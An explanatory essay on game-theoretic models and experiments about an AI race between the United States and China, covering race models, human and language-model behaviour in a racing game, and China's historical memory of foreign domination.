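When D and W are both 20, a lone racer expects 8, which beats 0, and a state facing a racer prefers −20 to −28. Both states race and get −20 when they could have had 0. If W is only 5, racing alone no longer pays, because a nine-in-ten chance of gaining 5 doesn't make up for a one-in-ten chance of losing 100. The state would still race against a racer. If D also falls to 10, the state would rather risk domination than add to the risk of catastrophe. (With D = 10 and W = 20, the result is the game of chicken, in which each state wants to race only if the other gives way.)

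The bottom two rows differ only in D. When D rises above about 11, or one-ninth of the loss from catastrophe, racing becomes the best response to a rival that races. Fear of domination enters a formal model by raising D, without making anyone irrational or changing any fact about AI.

The danger added by the second racer matters just as much. If p2 were equal to p1, joining the race would make the world no less safe, and any fear of domination would justify joining. People who say China will build superintelligence anyway are usually assuming something close to this. If a second racer makes both sides hurry, p2 could be far above p1, and D would have to be much larger to justify racing.

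Fear also makes a trust dilemma harder to escape. In the middle row, pausing leaves a state 8 worse off than racing if its rival races, and 5.5 better off if its rival pauses. The state should therefore pause only if it puts the chance of its rival racing below about 41 per cent. If D is 50 instead of 20, pausing while the rival races leaves the state 35 worse off, and the threshold falls to about 14 per cent. The state now needs much more confidence that its rival will pause, even though the payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual racing have not changed.

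The two states may not be equally afraid. If one has D = 10 and the other D = 20, with W = 5 for both, the less fearful state will pause whatever its rival does. The more fearful state would also pause if it knew this, but if it doesn't know, it may race even though its rival will pause.

### Trading safety for speed

The modelling of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care, and if the AI isn't safe, there is a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster.

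A team's payoff when a rival wins safely depends on "enmity", an early version of D. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

A team that takes slightly less care is slightly more likely to beat its rivals, which matters more to the team when enmity is higher. But it also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium, these two effects balance. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a level of care equal to μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity, n is the number of teams and μ is the range over which capability varies. With two teams and μ = 1, so that capability can matter as much as care, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.75 reduces the risk of disaster from 50 to 33 per cent, and lowering it to 0.5 or below reduces the risk to zero,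 even though the technology is unchanged.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows every other team's capability, the risk is 67 per cent at an enmity of 1 and 42 per cent at 0.5. Teams that know they are closely matched take almost no care, while teams that don't know their rivals' capability choose a more moderate level. Good intelligence about a rival's laboratories could therefore be harmful, at least in a model where each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do.

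The models leave out enmity above 1, which would describe a team that preferred disaster to its rival's victory, as in the slogan "Better dead than Red."

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Advocates of racing tend to assume a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the advocates' own premises lead to a trust dilemma. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. But they argue that such a powerful technology would raise the risks of war and of losing control. It would also give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the country as over foreign armies.

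Their most developed argument is about war. The United States could race without provoking an attack only if China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win. But a China that didn't understand superintelligence would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. A project of that size would be very hard to hide. And if China thought it could win, the race would be close, and the United States would not have the long lead that advocates count on for safety. China could also keep up by stealing the work, and if it couldn't steal it, it would have more reason to bomb the data centres.

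Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above eight in nine, compared with 41 per cent in the worked game. The threshold is so high because a state that wrongly trusts its rival loses only 1 point (getting 0 instead of 1), while a state that wrongly suspects its rival loses 8 (getting 2 instead of 10). They therefore conclude that an agreement could work even if inspectors could not catch every violation.

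They argue that the worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less perfect verification needs to be. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version for general readers, makes the same argument. This holds when the race is worse because catastrophe is worse. But in the worked game, raising D from 20 to 50 means the state needs far more assurance, even though the gap between racing and restraint is unchanged. A government that fears a race may therefore still refuse an imperfect treaty because it fears being cheated more.

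Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing is rational. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it races, accepting a 10 per cent chance of disaster to avoid a 20 per cent chance. The result depends on treating Chinese dominance as equal to extinction through loss of control. If China ran the same 10 per cent risk of losing control, racing would no longer be rational once Chinese dominance was less than about 44 per cent as bad as extinction. Even if the two were equally bad, racing would not be rational if a treaty brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent.

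Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who took the opposite view from "Better dead than Red". Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman say their case for restraint doesn't require anyone to agree with him.

It does require a treaty that states can check. Katzke and Futerman rely on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that they learn how to attack it. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be easier to inspect than AI in general, because it would need enormous data centres that are not yet part of the economy. They admit that more efficient algorithms, or training spread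 over many sites, could change this. Another difficulty is Rendall and colleagues' point that a bid for superintelligence may look like a company training its next product.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma and adjust one payoff at a time until they reach the other game. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
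|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who want to race | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that winning brings domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is a trust dilemma, mostly because of the change made from the row above. In that earlier row, a state still can't do worse by racing, since it gets 3 either way if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Someone who accepts everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about danger and domination, but thinks cooperation with Beijing would achieve little, could still choose to race.

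On the other hand, the last column never changes, though perhaps it should. If the winner of the race probably can't dominate the loser, winning is worth less, but coming second is also less bad. Raising the 0 for coming second above 1 would make holding back the best reply even to a racer. The two also mention that extinction may be far worse than a rival's victory, which would lower the payoff from a mutual race and have the same effect. Their tables may therefore understate their case, because they keep D at the value that advocates of racing give it.

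### Leaders and followers

In these games the two countries are equals, but in 2026 the United States is ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one state a lead in capability and ask how bad a loss of control must be before each state prefers to pause.

In their model a state that races adds 0.15 to its capability, and if it wins it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure they base on surveys of experts. A safe win is worth 1. In a winner-takes-all race, a safe loss is worth 0. Losing control costs both states C, which the model measures against the value of winning, so C = 5 means that catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good. When the better-placed state usually but not always wins (an uncertainty setting of 0.1), their formulas give these outcomes:

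| Leader's lead in capability | Both race | Trust dilemma | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A follower 0.1 behind can overtake a careful leader by cutting corners, because racing adds 0.15. The follower is therefore hard to persuade not to race, and the leader races in response. A follower 0.2 behind will probably lose even if it races, so a fairly low C is enough for the leader to pause, but the follower may still race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

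The table partly supports the claim by Aschenbrenner and Anthropic that a longer lead makes AI safer. At C = 2, both states race when the lead is 0.1, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. When the lead is 0.2, the leader pauses, so catastrophe can happen only if the follower wins, and the chance falls to about 6 per cent. However, the model doesn't include what it takes to extend the lead from 0.1 to 0.2, or how the follower reacts to being pushed further behind.

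Fear of domination affects these results through the winner's advantage, which is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning instead of nothing, the upper threshold for two equal states falls from 8.9 to 5.9, and the lower one from 1.6 to 0.8. Fear of domination also affects C, which measures how much worse catastrophe is than losing, since a winner-takes-all loss counts as 0 and a catastrophe as −C. For someone who thinks Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction, C is zero, and both states race in every row of the table.

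More uncertainty about who will win favours restraint. If the uncertainty setting doubles to 0.2, the thresholds for equal states drop to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then improves a state's odds of winning by less.

The formulas describe something weaker than the moratorium in the title. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still gets superintelligence safely. The states are choosing between careful and hasty development more than deciding on a ban. A real ban would remove the prize as well as the danger, so a leader might like it less than this model suggests.

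Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would move the world towards a mutual pause. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 to 2025 and comes from Western countries, so it is a poor guide to how Beijing sees the risk. Trump's reluctance in September 2026 to add guardrails suggests that concern among researchers and voters has not decided Washington's position either.

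### Races that take time

In all these models each state chooses once, although real governments can watch each other, slow down and change their minds. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the think tank RAND, lets states consider what AI earns before AGI arrives and their beliefs about costs and timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that dangers that accumulate on the way to AGI, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, could create conditions for cooperation.

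*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, gives the fullest account of a race over time. It models two companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger as long as the leading company's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits becomes possible, and may become more likely as capability gets further ahead. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

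"Pacing" means moving along the safety line at speed g. Whether companies race or pace depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster would strike if they raced:

- **Hazard below (1 − g)(α − β):** only racing is an equilibrium. Racing together raises profits by more than the danger costs, so the companies don't even want to slow down together.
- **Hazard between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a trust dilemma.
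- **Hazard above (1 − g)α:** only pacing is an equilibrium. The danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down, at least for a while, even if its rival never does.

For α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9 in which one company is slightly ahead. If the leader slows to the safe speed while its rival keeps racing, it expects 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits. If it races at once, it expects 0.3448, which is 1.5 per cent more, so it races. If the rival would instead slow down after catching up, the leader's slowing down leads to permanent safety, and both companies are better off.

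Faster safety research favours pacing, because a company that keeps to the safe speed then gives up less growth. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance from the safety line, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI can advance.

The nearest equivalent of D in this model is β, the harm that a rival's progress does. In the worked game, D can only encourage racing, because two racers that avoid catastrophe end up level, with no harm to either. The effect of β is less simple. With a constant hazard, a higher β lowers the bottom cutoff and leaves the top one unchanged, so mutual pacing becomes possible at lower levels of danger. When both companies race, each is also harmed by the other's progress, so a higher β makes a truce more valuable. Fear of a rival can therefore give two states a reason to cooperate, provided that each can see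 quickly whether the other is keeping the agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens when a company's models stay secret for some time before release. A company that cheats on a pacing agreement builds up a head start during that time, and a higher β makes the head start more valuable. With g = 0.5 and six months of secrecy, the head start is worth three months of development at full speed. In the middle range of hazard, pacing survives only if the period of secrecy is short enough. If the hazard is high enough, pacing survives however long the secrecy lasts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the period of secrecy, and mention the American evaluation group METR. Washington and Beijing have no similar arrangement. The channel they agreed on in September 2026 is for reporting incidents, and neither government would learn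 from it how far the other country's unreleased models have come.

Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information raises the risk, but in their model each team chooses only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting corners. Companies that interact repeatedly can use the same information to reward restraint or punish cheating. Between governments, the effect of sharing information probably depends on whether they have an agreement to enforce.

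Whether a race stops also depends on how far each side trusts the other to be rational. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model, in which stopping is irreversible and each company suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. The danger is great enough that each would stop if the other did. If trust is low, every equilibrium is certain to end in disaster. At intermediate levels, the companies may stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational companies very probably stop. Detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can do harm at intermediate levels, because each company may then prefer to keep going until it sees the other stop. An American official who is sure that the Communist Party will race whatever happens, or a Chinese official who is sure of the same about Washington, has the low trust that makes disaster certain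 in the model, even if both governments would like to stop.

### What the models leave out

The most obvious omission from these models is that neither country is a single player. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also plays a domestic game with a four-year cycle, and may choose what helps before the next election over what helps the country later. Companies are also racing each other. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. If they were sincere, their companies are in a trust dilemma inside the national one. The number of players can greatly change the result. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 0.5, μ = 1 and nobody knowing anyone's capability, the risk of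 disaster is zero with two teams and 60 per cent with five. Two governments that agreed to pause would have to stop all their companies.

Nobody has measured D for Xi or Trump, so a modeller can get either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma by choosing suitable numbers. One forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, demonstrates this with sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of catastrophe. The arguments for a trust dilemma are also not fully independent of each other. Dung is an author of *Against racing to AGI*, of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and of the paper with Rendall, and two of Roussel's other co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. These ties don't make the algebra wrong, but they make the agreement among these papers weaker evidence than it would be if the papers were independent.

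A model in which states can only race or pause also leaves out chip controls, theft, sabotage and continued development under stricter safety rules. Katzke and Futerman discuss pre-emptive attack at length, but in their game the possibility of an attack only makes racing less attractive, and no player can choose to attack.

The worked game assumes that two states that pause are level, but a pause in late 2026 would freeze an American lead. Suppose China regarded that as a loss of 6 instead of 0, with D = 20 and W = 5 as before. Its loss from racing alone would be only 5.5, so it would race even if the United States had stopped. A country that remembers foreign powers setting the terms on which it could develop might well put the loss from a pause higher than 6. China could therefore find an offer to stop at current positions unacceptable even if the United States thought it generous.

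Equilibrium analysis also assumes that players calculate correctly. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three ranges if players must always play safe or always play unsafe. Only unsafe play is stable when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52 per cent, only safe play is stable above about 92 per cent, and either is stable in between. Experiments can test whether players behave as these calculations predict.

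## Laboratory experiments on racing and falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a game in which two players each run a company and compete for "technological supremacy". Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished, and matched them in pairs.

In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more straight away. If both choose Safe, each gets 1 point, and if both choose Unsafe, each gets 2. If they differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who has gone further at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

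A winner who chose Unsafe in any round may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk, p, of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. When p is 60 per cent, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. The loser keeps the points from each round, with no risk of a setback.

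### When safety pays

Two players who always choose Safe each expect 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the prize, or 59 in total. Two who always choose Unsafe would each have 18 + 50 = 68 points, but they keep them only if they avoid a setback. If the probability of a setback is p, they each expect 68(1 − p), so mutual safety is better when p is above 9/68, or about 13 per cent.

| Maximum risk (p) | Both always Safe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices by real players |
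|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 56% |

The last column covers choices from the second round on. At 10 per cent, just below the threshold, players earn slightly more if both are reckless than if both are safe. If both are reckless at 60 per cent, each player loses more than half of what they could have had, and at 90 per cent nearly nine-tenths. Yet players chose Unsafe only 8 percentage points less often at 60 per cent than at 10 per cent, and no less often at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent.

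Even the 8-point difference is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent version later, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the difference isn't statistically significant.

The players' choices may have been reasonable, because the 13 per cent threshold is for two people who can rely on each other. Players who can't must consider what the other will do, and the equilibrium thresholds for always playing Safe or always playing Unsafe are much higher. A player can also cheat only once. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move wins by half a step. With p at 60 per cent, the chance of a setback is then under 7 per cent, and the cheat's expected score is about 103 points instead of 59.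 With p at 90 per cent, it is still about 99.

When the risk is high, a player can also score more by losing. Suppose p is 90 per cent and the rival always chooses Unsafe. A player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind, can't suffer a setback and keeps about 17 points. Choosing Unsafe from the start leads to a tie and an expected 7 points. In a real AI race, losing would not protect a player if the winner lost control of its AI.

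### Being behind

Han had funding from a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, but he and Fernández Domingos registered their main predictions in advance and reported that these had failed. They had expected players to choose Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, and players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. They looked at who was ahead and who was behind only afterwards, and call that result exploratory.

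The link between falling behind and choosing Unsafe is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe move, the relationship reverses, and players further ahead are more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler regression that doesn't separate these cases, players who are ahead choose Unsafe slightly more often, though this could be due to chance.

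The rival's last move matters more. In the simpler regression, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just chosen it. The players seem to have been reacting to the rival's recklessness more than trying to make up lost ground.

The game also can't isolate the effect of being ahead or behind, because players get ahead by playing Unsafe. People who like to play Unsafe will tend to be leaders, which could hide a real tendency for followers to take risks. To avoid this, researchers would have to assign head starts at random.

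In *'Last-place Aversion'*, Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2014) put 84 people into groups of six to play a game about money. In each of nine rounds, a computer randomly gave every player a different sum between $1.75 and $3.00 and showed everyone the ranking. Each player then chose between a certain 13 cents and a gamble with practically the same expected value, with a 75 per cent chance of winning 50 cents and a 25 per cent chance of losing $1. Players in last place gambled about 13 percentage points more often than those in the top four places. Because the ranking was random, this is good evidence that being last caused the extra gambling.

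The effect was limited to last place, and fifth-place players gambled no more than the leaders. In a second version, where money carried over from round to round, fifth-place players did gamble more, perhaps because they were in danger of dropping to last. People near the bottom did not gamble more in rounds where the last-place player couldn't catch the fifth-place player even by winning. If countries behaved the same way, a country that was behind would take the most risks while it could still catch the leader, which is roughly the position Anthropic placed China in in May 2026.

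In a race between two countries, the follower is both second and last, while the leader is both first and second to last. In the hypothetical competitions of *Preferences for rank in competition*, people sought risk when they were second and avoided it when they were second to last. This suggests that China, as the follower, would gamble and the United States, as the leader, would be careful. The fifth-place players who gambled when money carried over suggest the opposite for the United States. The experiments therefore give some support to the idea that a country that is behind will take risks, but they provide less evidence about a leader that is afraid of being overtaken, which is the American position in the race narrative.

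### Keeping up while wanting a ban

There is better evidence that people copy their rivals, although it comes from parents choosing AI tools for their teenagers. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked 993 American parents how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription if 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI. To encourage honest answers, some randomly chosen parents would get the subscription or a cash bonus, depending on what they had said. Parents would pay over 60 per cent more if 80 per cent of other teenagers used AI than if 20 per cent did.

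The researchers also told about half the parents, chosen at random, of a study in which pupils with unrestricted AI later did nearly 20 per cent worse on a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to thinking skills. They were willing to pay just as much as the others, but 57 per cent of them would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44 per cent of the rest.

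Bursztyn and colleagues think companies and countries may be under the same pressure. They did not test this, and a parent buying homework help is in a very different position from a government building superintelligence. Still, the result shows that someone can keep racing while sincerely wanting everyone to stop, so a country's decision to build quickly does not prove that it would reject a mutual limit. The result also suggests that publicising the dangers of AI may increase support for a treaty without slowing anyone down in the meantime.

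### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, most of them small and cheap, play Fernández Domingos and Han's game. Each model played against copies of itself. Both designers of the original experiment are co-authors.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The most cautious model, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, did so 17 per cent of the time, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 per cent. Google's three Gemini Flash models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

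The models also differed in how they responded to risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12 and 15 per cent of the time whatever the maximum risk. Gemini 3 Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum was 10 per cent, and 54 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. This is close to the best strategy, according to the 13 per cent calculation, for two players who are sure to act alike, as two copies of one model nearly are.

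People's play varied much more than the models' did. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three of them, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but it did not play like a person. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but it was of little use for predicting what GPT-5.4-nano did.

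When Pham and colleagues changed a line in the prompt to describe the company's executive as very keen on risk instead of very averse to it, Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured appetite for risk had almost no connection with how they played. An analyst who used a language model to predict how Beijing would behave in a race would therefore learn more about the model and the prompt than about Beijing.

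It also isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time.

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger races. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither chose Unsafe steadily more often as rivals were added, unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which become more reckless with more rivals. But this is not a fair test of that model, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

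Position in the race had no consistent effect on the models' choices. With no description of its executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. With a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal arises because companies that keep choosing Unsafe end up in front, a cause-and-effect problem that also affects the human experiment. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depended on its position.

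Models differ just as much when they play officials. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes stories. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. All the models together averaged 47 per cent in prisoner's dilemmas and 57 per cent in stag hunts, a smaller gap than game theorists might expect. GPT-5.2 even cooperated less in stag hunts (31 per cent) than in prisoner's dilemmas (59 per cent).

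### From companies to countries

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players ran companies rather than countries, and the whole prize was worth £2. A player who lost the race outright instead of tying missed half the prize, so the loss from coming second (D in the worked game) was about £1. The winner did not go on to rule the loser, and nothing in the game resembled the memory of an earlier defeat.

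Even so, people often matched a rival's risky moves. A reckless race therefore doesn't require fear of conquest, and rivalry between companies might be enough to produce one. The experiment can't show how much more risk people would take if they did fear conquest.

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI, is closer to the real rivalry. Players act as the United States, China and the big AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of the game's three senior facilitators from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Players usually split into national blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its most powerful AI. As a result, the facilitators became more worried about war. They also grew more willing to accept China "winning", especially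 if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to see such guarantees, for democracies and non-democracies alike, as critical to a good outcome.

Such a guarantee, if credible, would lower D because the loser would have less to fear. But the evidence that guarantees prevent attacks comes from three people's recollections of a game designed partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had no comparison group. Testing the effect would require offering guarantees in randomly chosen games and comparing how often the losing side went to war with and without them.

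## China's memory of foreign domination and its AI policy

When Chinese officials explain their AI policy, they mostly write about competition, growth and social order, and it is usually other people who mention the Opium War. Many commentators think the policy is driven by the memory of such defeats, which Chinese schoolchildren learn about and in which the country lost territory, control of its ports and eventually millions of lives. Chinese leaders have indeed argued for decades that a weak country must master advanced technology or be bullied.

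### From the Opium War to 1949

In 1839 the Chinese official Lin Zexu destroyed British merchants' opium at Humen, on the southern coast. Britain sent a fleet with armed steamships that the Chinese could not stop. Under the treaty of 1842, China gave up Hong Kong Island, opened five ports to foreign trade and paid an indemnity. In 1860, at the end of a second war, British and French troops burned the emperor's Summer Palace outside Beijing, while Russia took a large area in the north-east. Japan took Taiwan in 1895, and in 1900 soldiers from eight countries occupied Beijing. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937, beginning a war in which well over ten million Chinese died.

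Unlike India, China never became a colony. Chinese governments still ruled most of the country, but foreigners in the treaty ports answered to their own countries' courts, and for most of the period of foreign domination China could not set its own tariffs. Communist Party historians call this condition "semi-colonial". This partial loss of control is a closer precedent for dependence on foreign chips or models than outright conquest would be.

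The Communist Party built its claim to rule on having ended foreign domination. In September 1949 Mao Zedong proclaimed that China would "no longer be a nation subject to insult and humiliation" (quoted in the Made in China Journal). The Party gave this history much more weight in schools in the early 1990s, after the Tiananmen protests. According to a 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, every pupil now learns how the last dynasty, the Qing, closed the country off, missed the industrial revolution and lost to the Europeans and the Japanese.

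The version taught in classrooms is selective. The Taiping civil war of 1850–64 killed perhaps 20 million people, far more than the foreign invasions of the nineteenth century, and most of the fighting was between Chinese. The historian Zhu Weizheng has argued that China lost because its politics were backward. If so, the remedy would be political reform rather than the industry and technology emphasised in classrooms.

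### "Those who fall behind get beaten"

The maxim "those who fall behind get beaten" comes from Stalin (1931), in *The Tasks of Business Executives*. He was answering people who asked whether the Soviet Union could industrialise a little more slowly. He refused, saying that a list of peoples, from the Mongol khans to the Japanese barons, had beaten old Russia "because it was profitable and could be done with impunity". He said the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or go under.

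From the beginning, the maxim was an argument against slowing down, so it is easy to apply to AI. It was odd for China to borrow it, since the backward Russia that Stalin pitied had itself taken Chinese land.

Asterisk dates Mao's adaptation of the phrase to 1956. In *Talk by Mao Zedong at an Enlarged Meeting*, a speech from April of that year, Mao (1956) told the Politburo that China needed the atomic bomb: "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing". The published excerpt contains the idea but not Stalin's wording. Mao advised cutting military and administrative spending from 30 to about 20 per cent of the budget and building more factories, arguing that anyone who really wanted the bomb would put the economy first. He also recalled that the Communists had defeated Japan and the Nationalists with "millet and rifles", so in his own experience the side with worse technology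 could win.

Mao returned to the theme in December 1964, two months after China's first nuclear test. In *China Will Take a Giant Stride Forward* (1964), he wrote that China could not "trail behind" other countries in technology at a snail's pace, and had to break with convention to become a powerful socialist country. This passage appeals to ambition and does not mention invaders.

Xi Jinping used the maxim itself in December 2015, in a speech on the Party's training schools. He added that the poor go hungry and those without a voice get scolded. He said the Party had largely solved the problems of being beaten and going hungry, but not that of being scolded, because foreigners still criticised China and China could not make itself heard. A Chinese leader who quotes the maxim may therefore be praising the Party for its past success rather than expressing a present fear.

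Commentators are usually the ones who apply the maxim to AI. Selina Xu, who leads research on China and AI for Eric Schmidt, does so at length in *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists*, published in The Ideas Letter. She writes that Chinese children learn the saying at school, and concludes that China must either conquer technology or be conquered by other people's. In her view, neither the state nor society thinks it can risk slowing down. The closest she comes to citing an official text is the leadership's phrase about the "next round" of scientific and industrial revolution, which she takes to mean that China must not miss this one as it missed the last. That is a fair interpretation, but a government with no grievances could use the same phrase simply because it wanted to be early.

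Beijing has officially pushed back against proposals to slow AI down, but Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describe the mood in China's technology and policy circles as scepticism rather than rejection, much like the mood in America. The maxim therefore does not seem to settle the question for most Chinese experts. If it did, they would reject such proposals outright, as Stalin rejected calls to slow industrialisation.

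### From AlphaGo to the 2017 plan

Google's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. In May 2017 it played Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in Wuzhen in eastern China, and won all three games. Chinese censors stopped websites from showing the match live. The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the New Generation AI Development Plan six weeks later, on 8 July, and released it on 20 July. These events make an appealing story, in which a foreign machine defeats the national champion on Chinese soil, at a game the Chinese invented, and the government vows to catch up.

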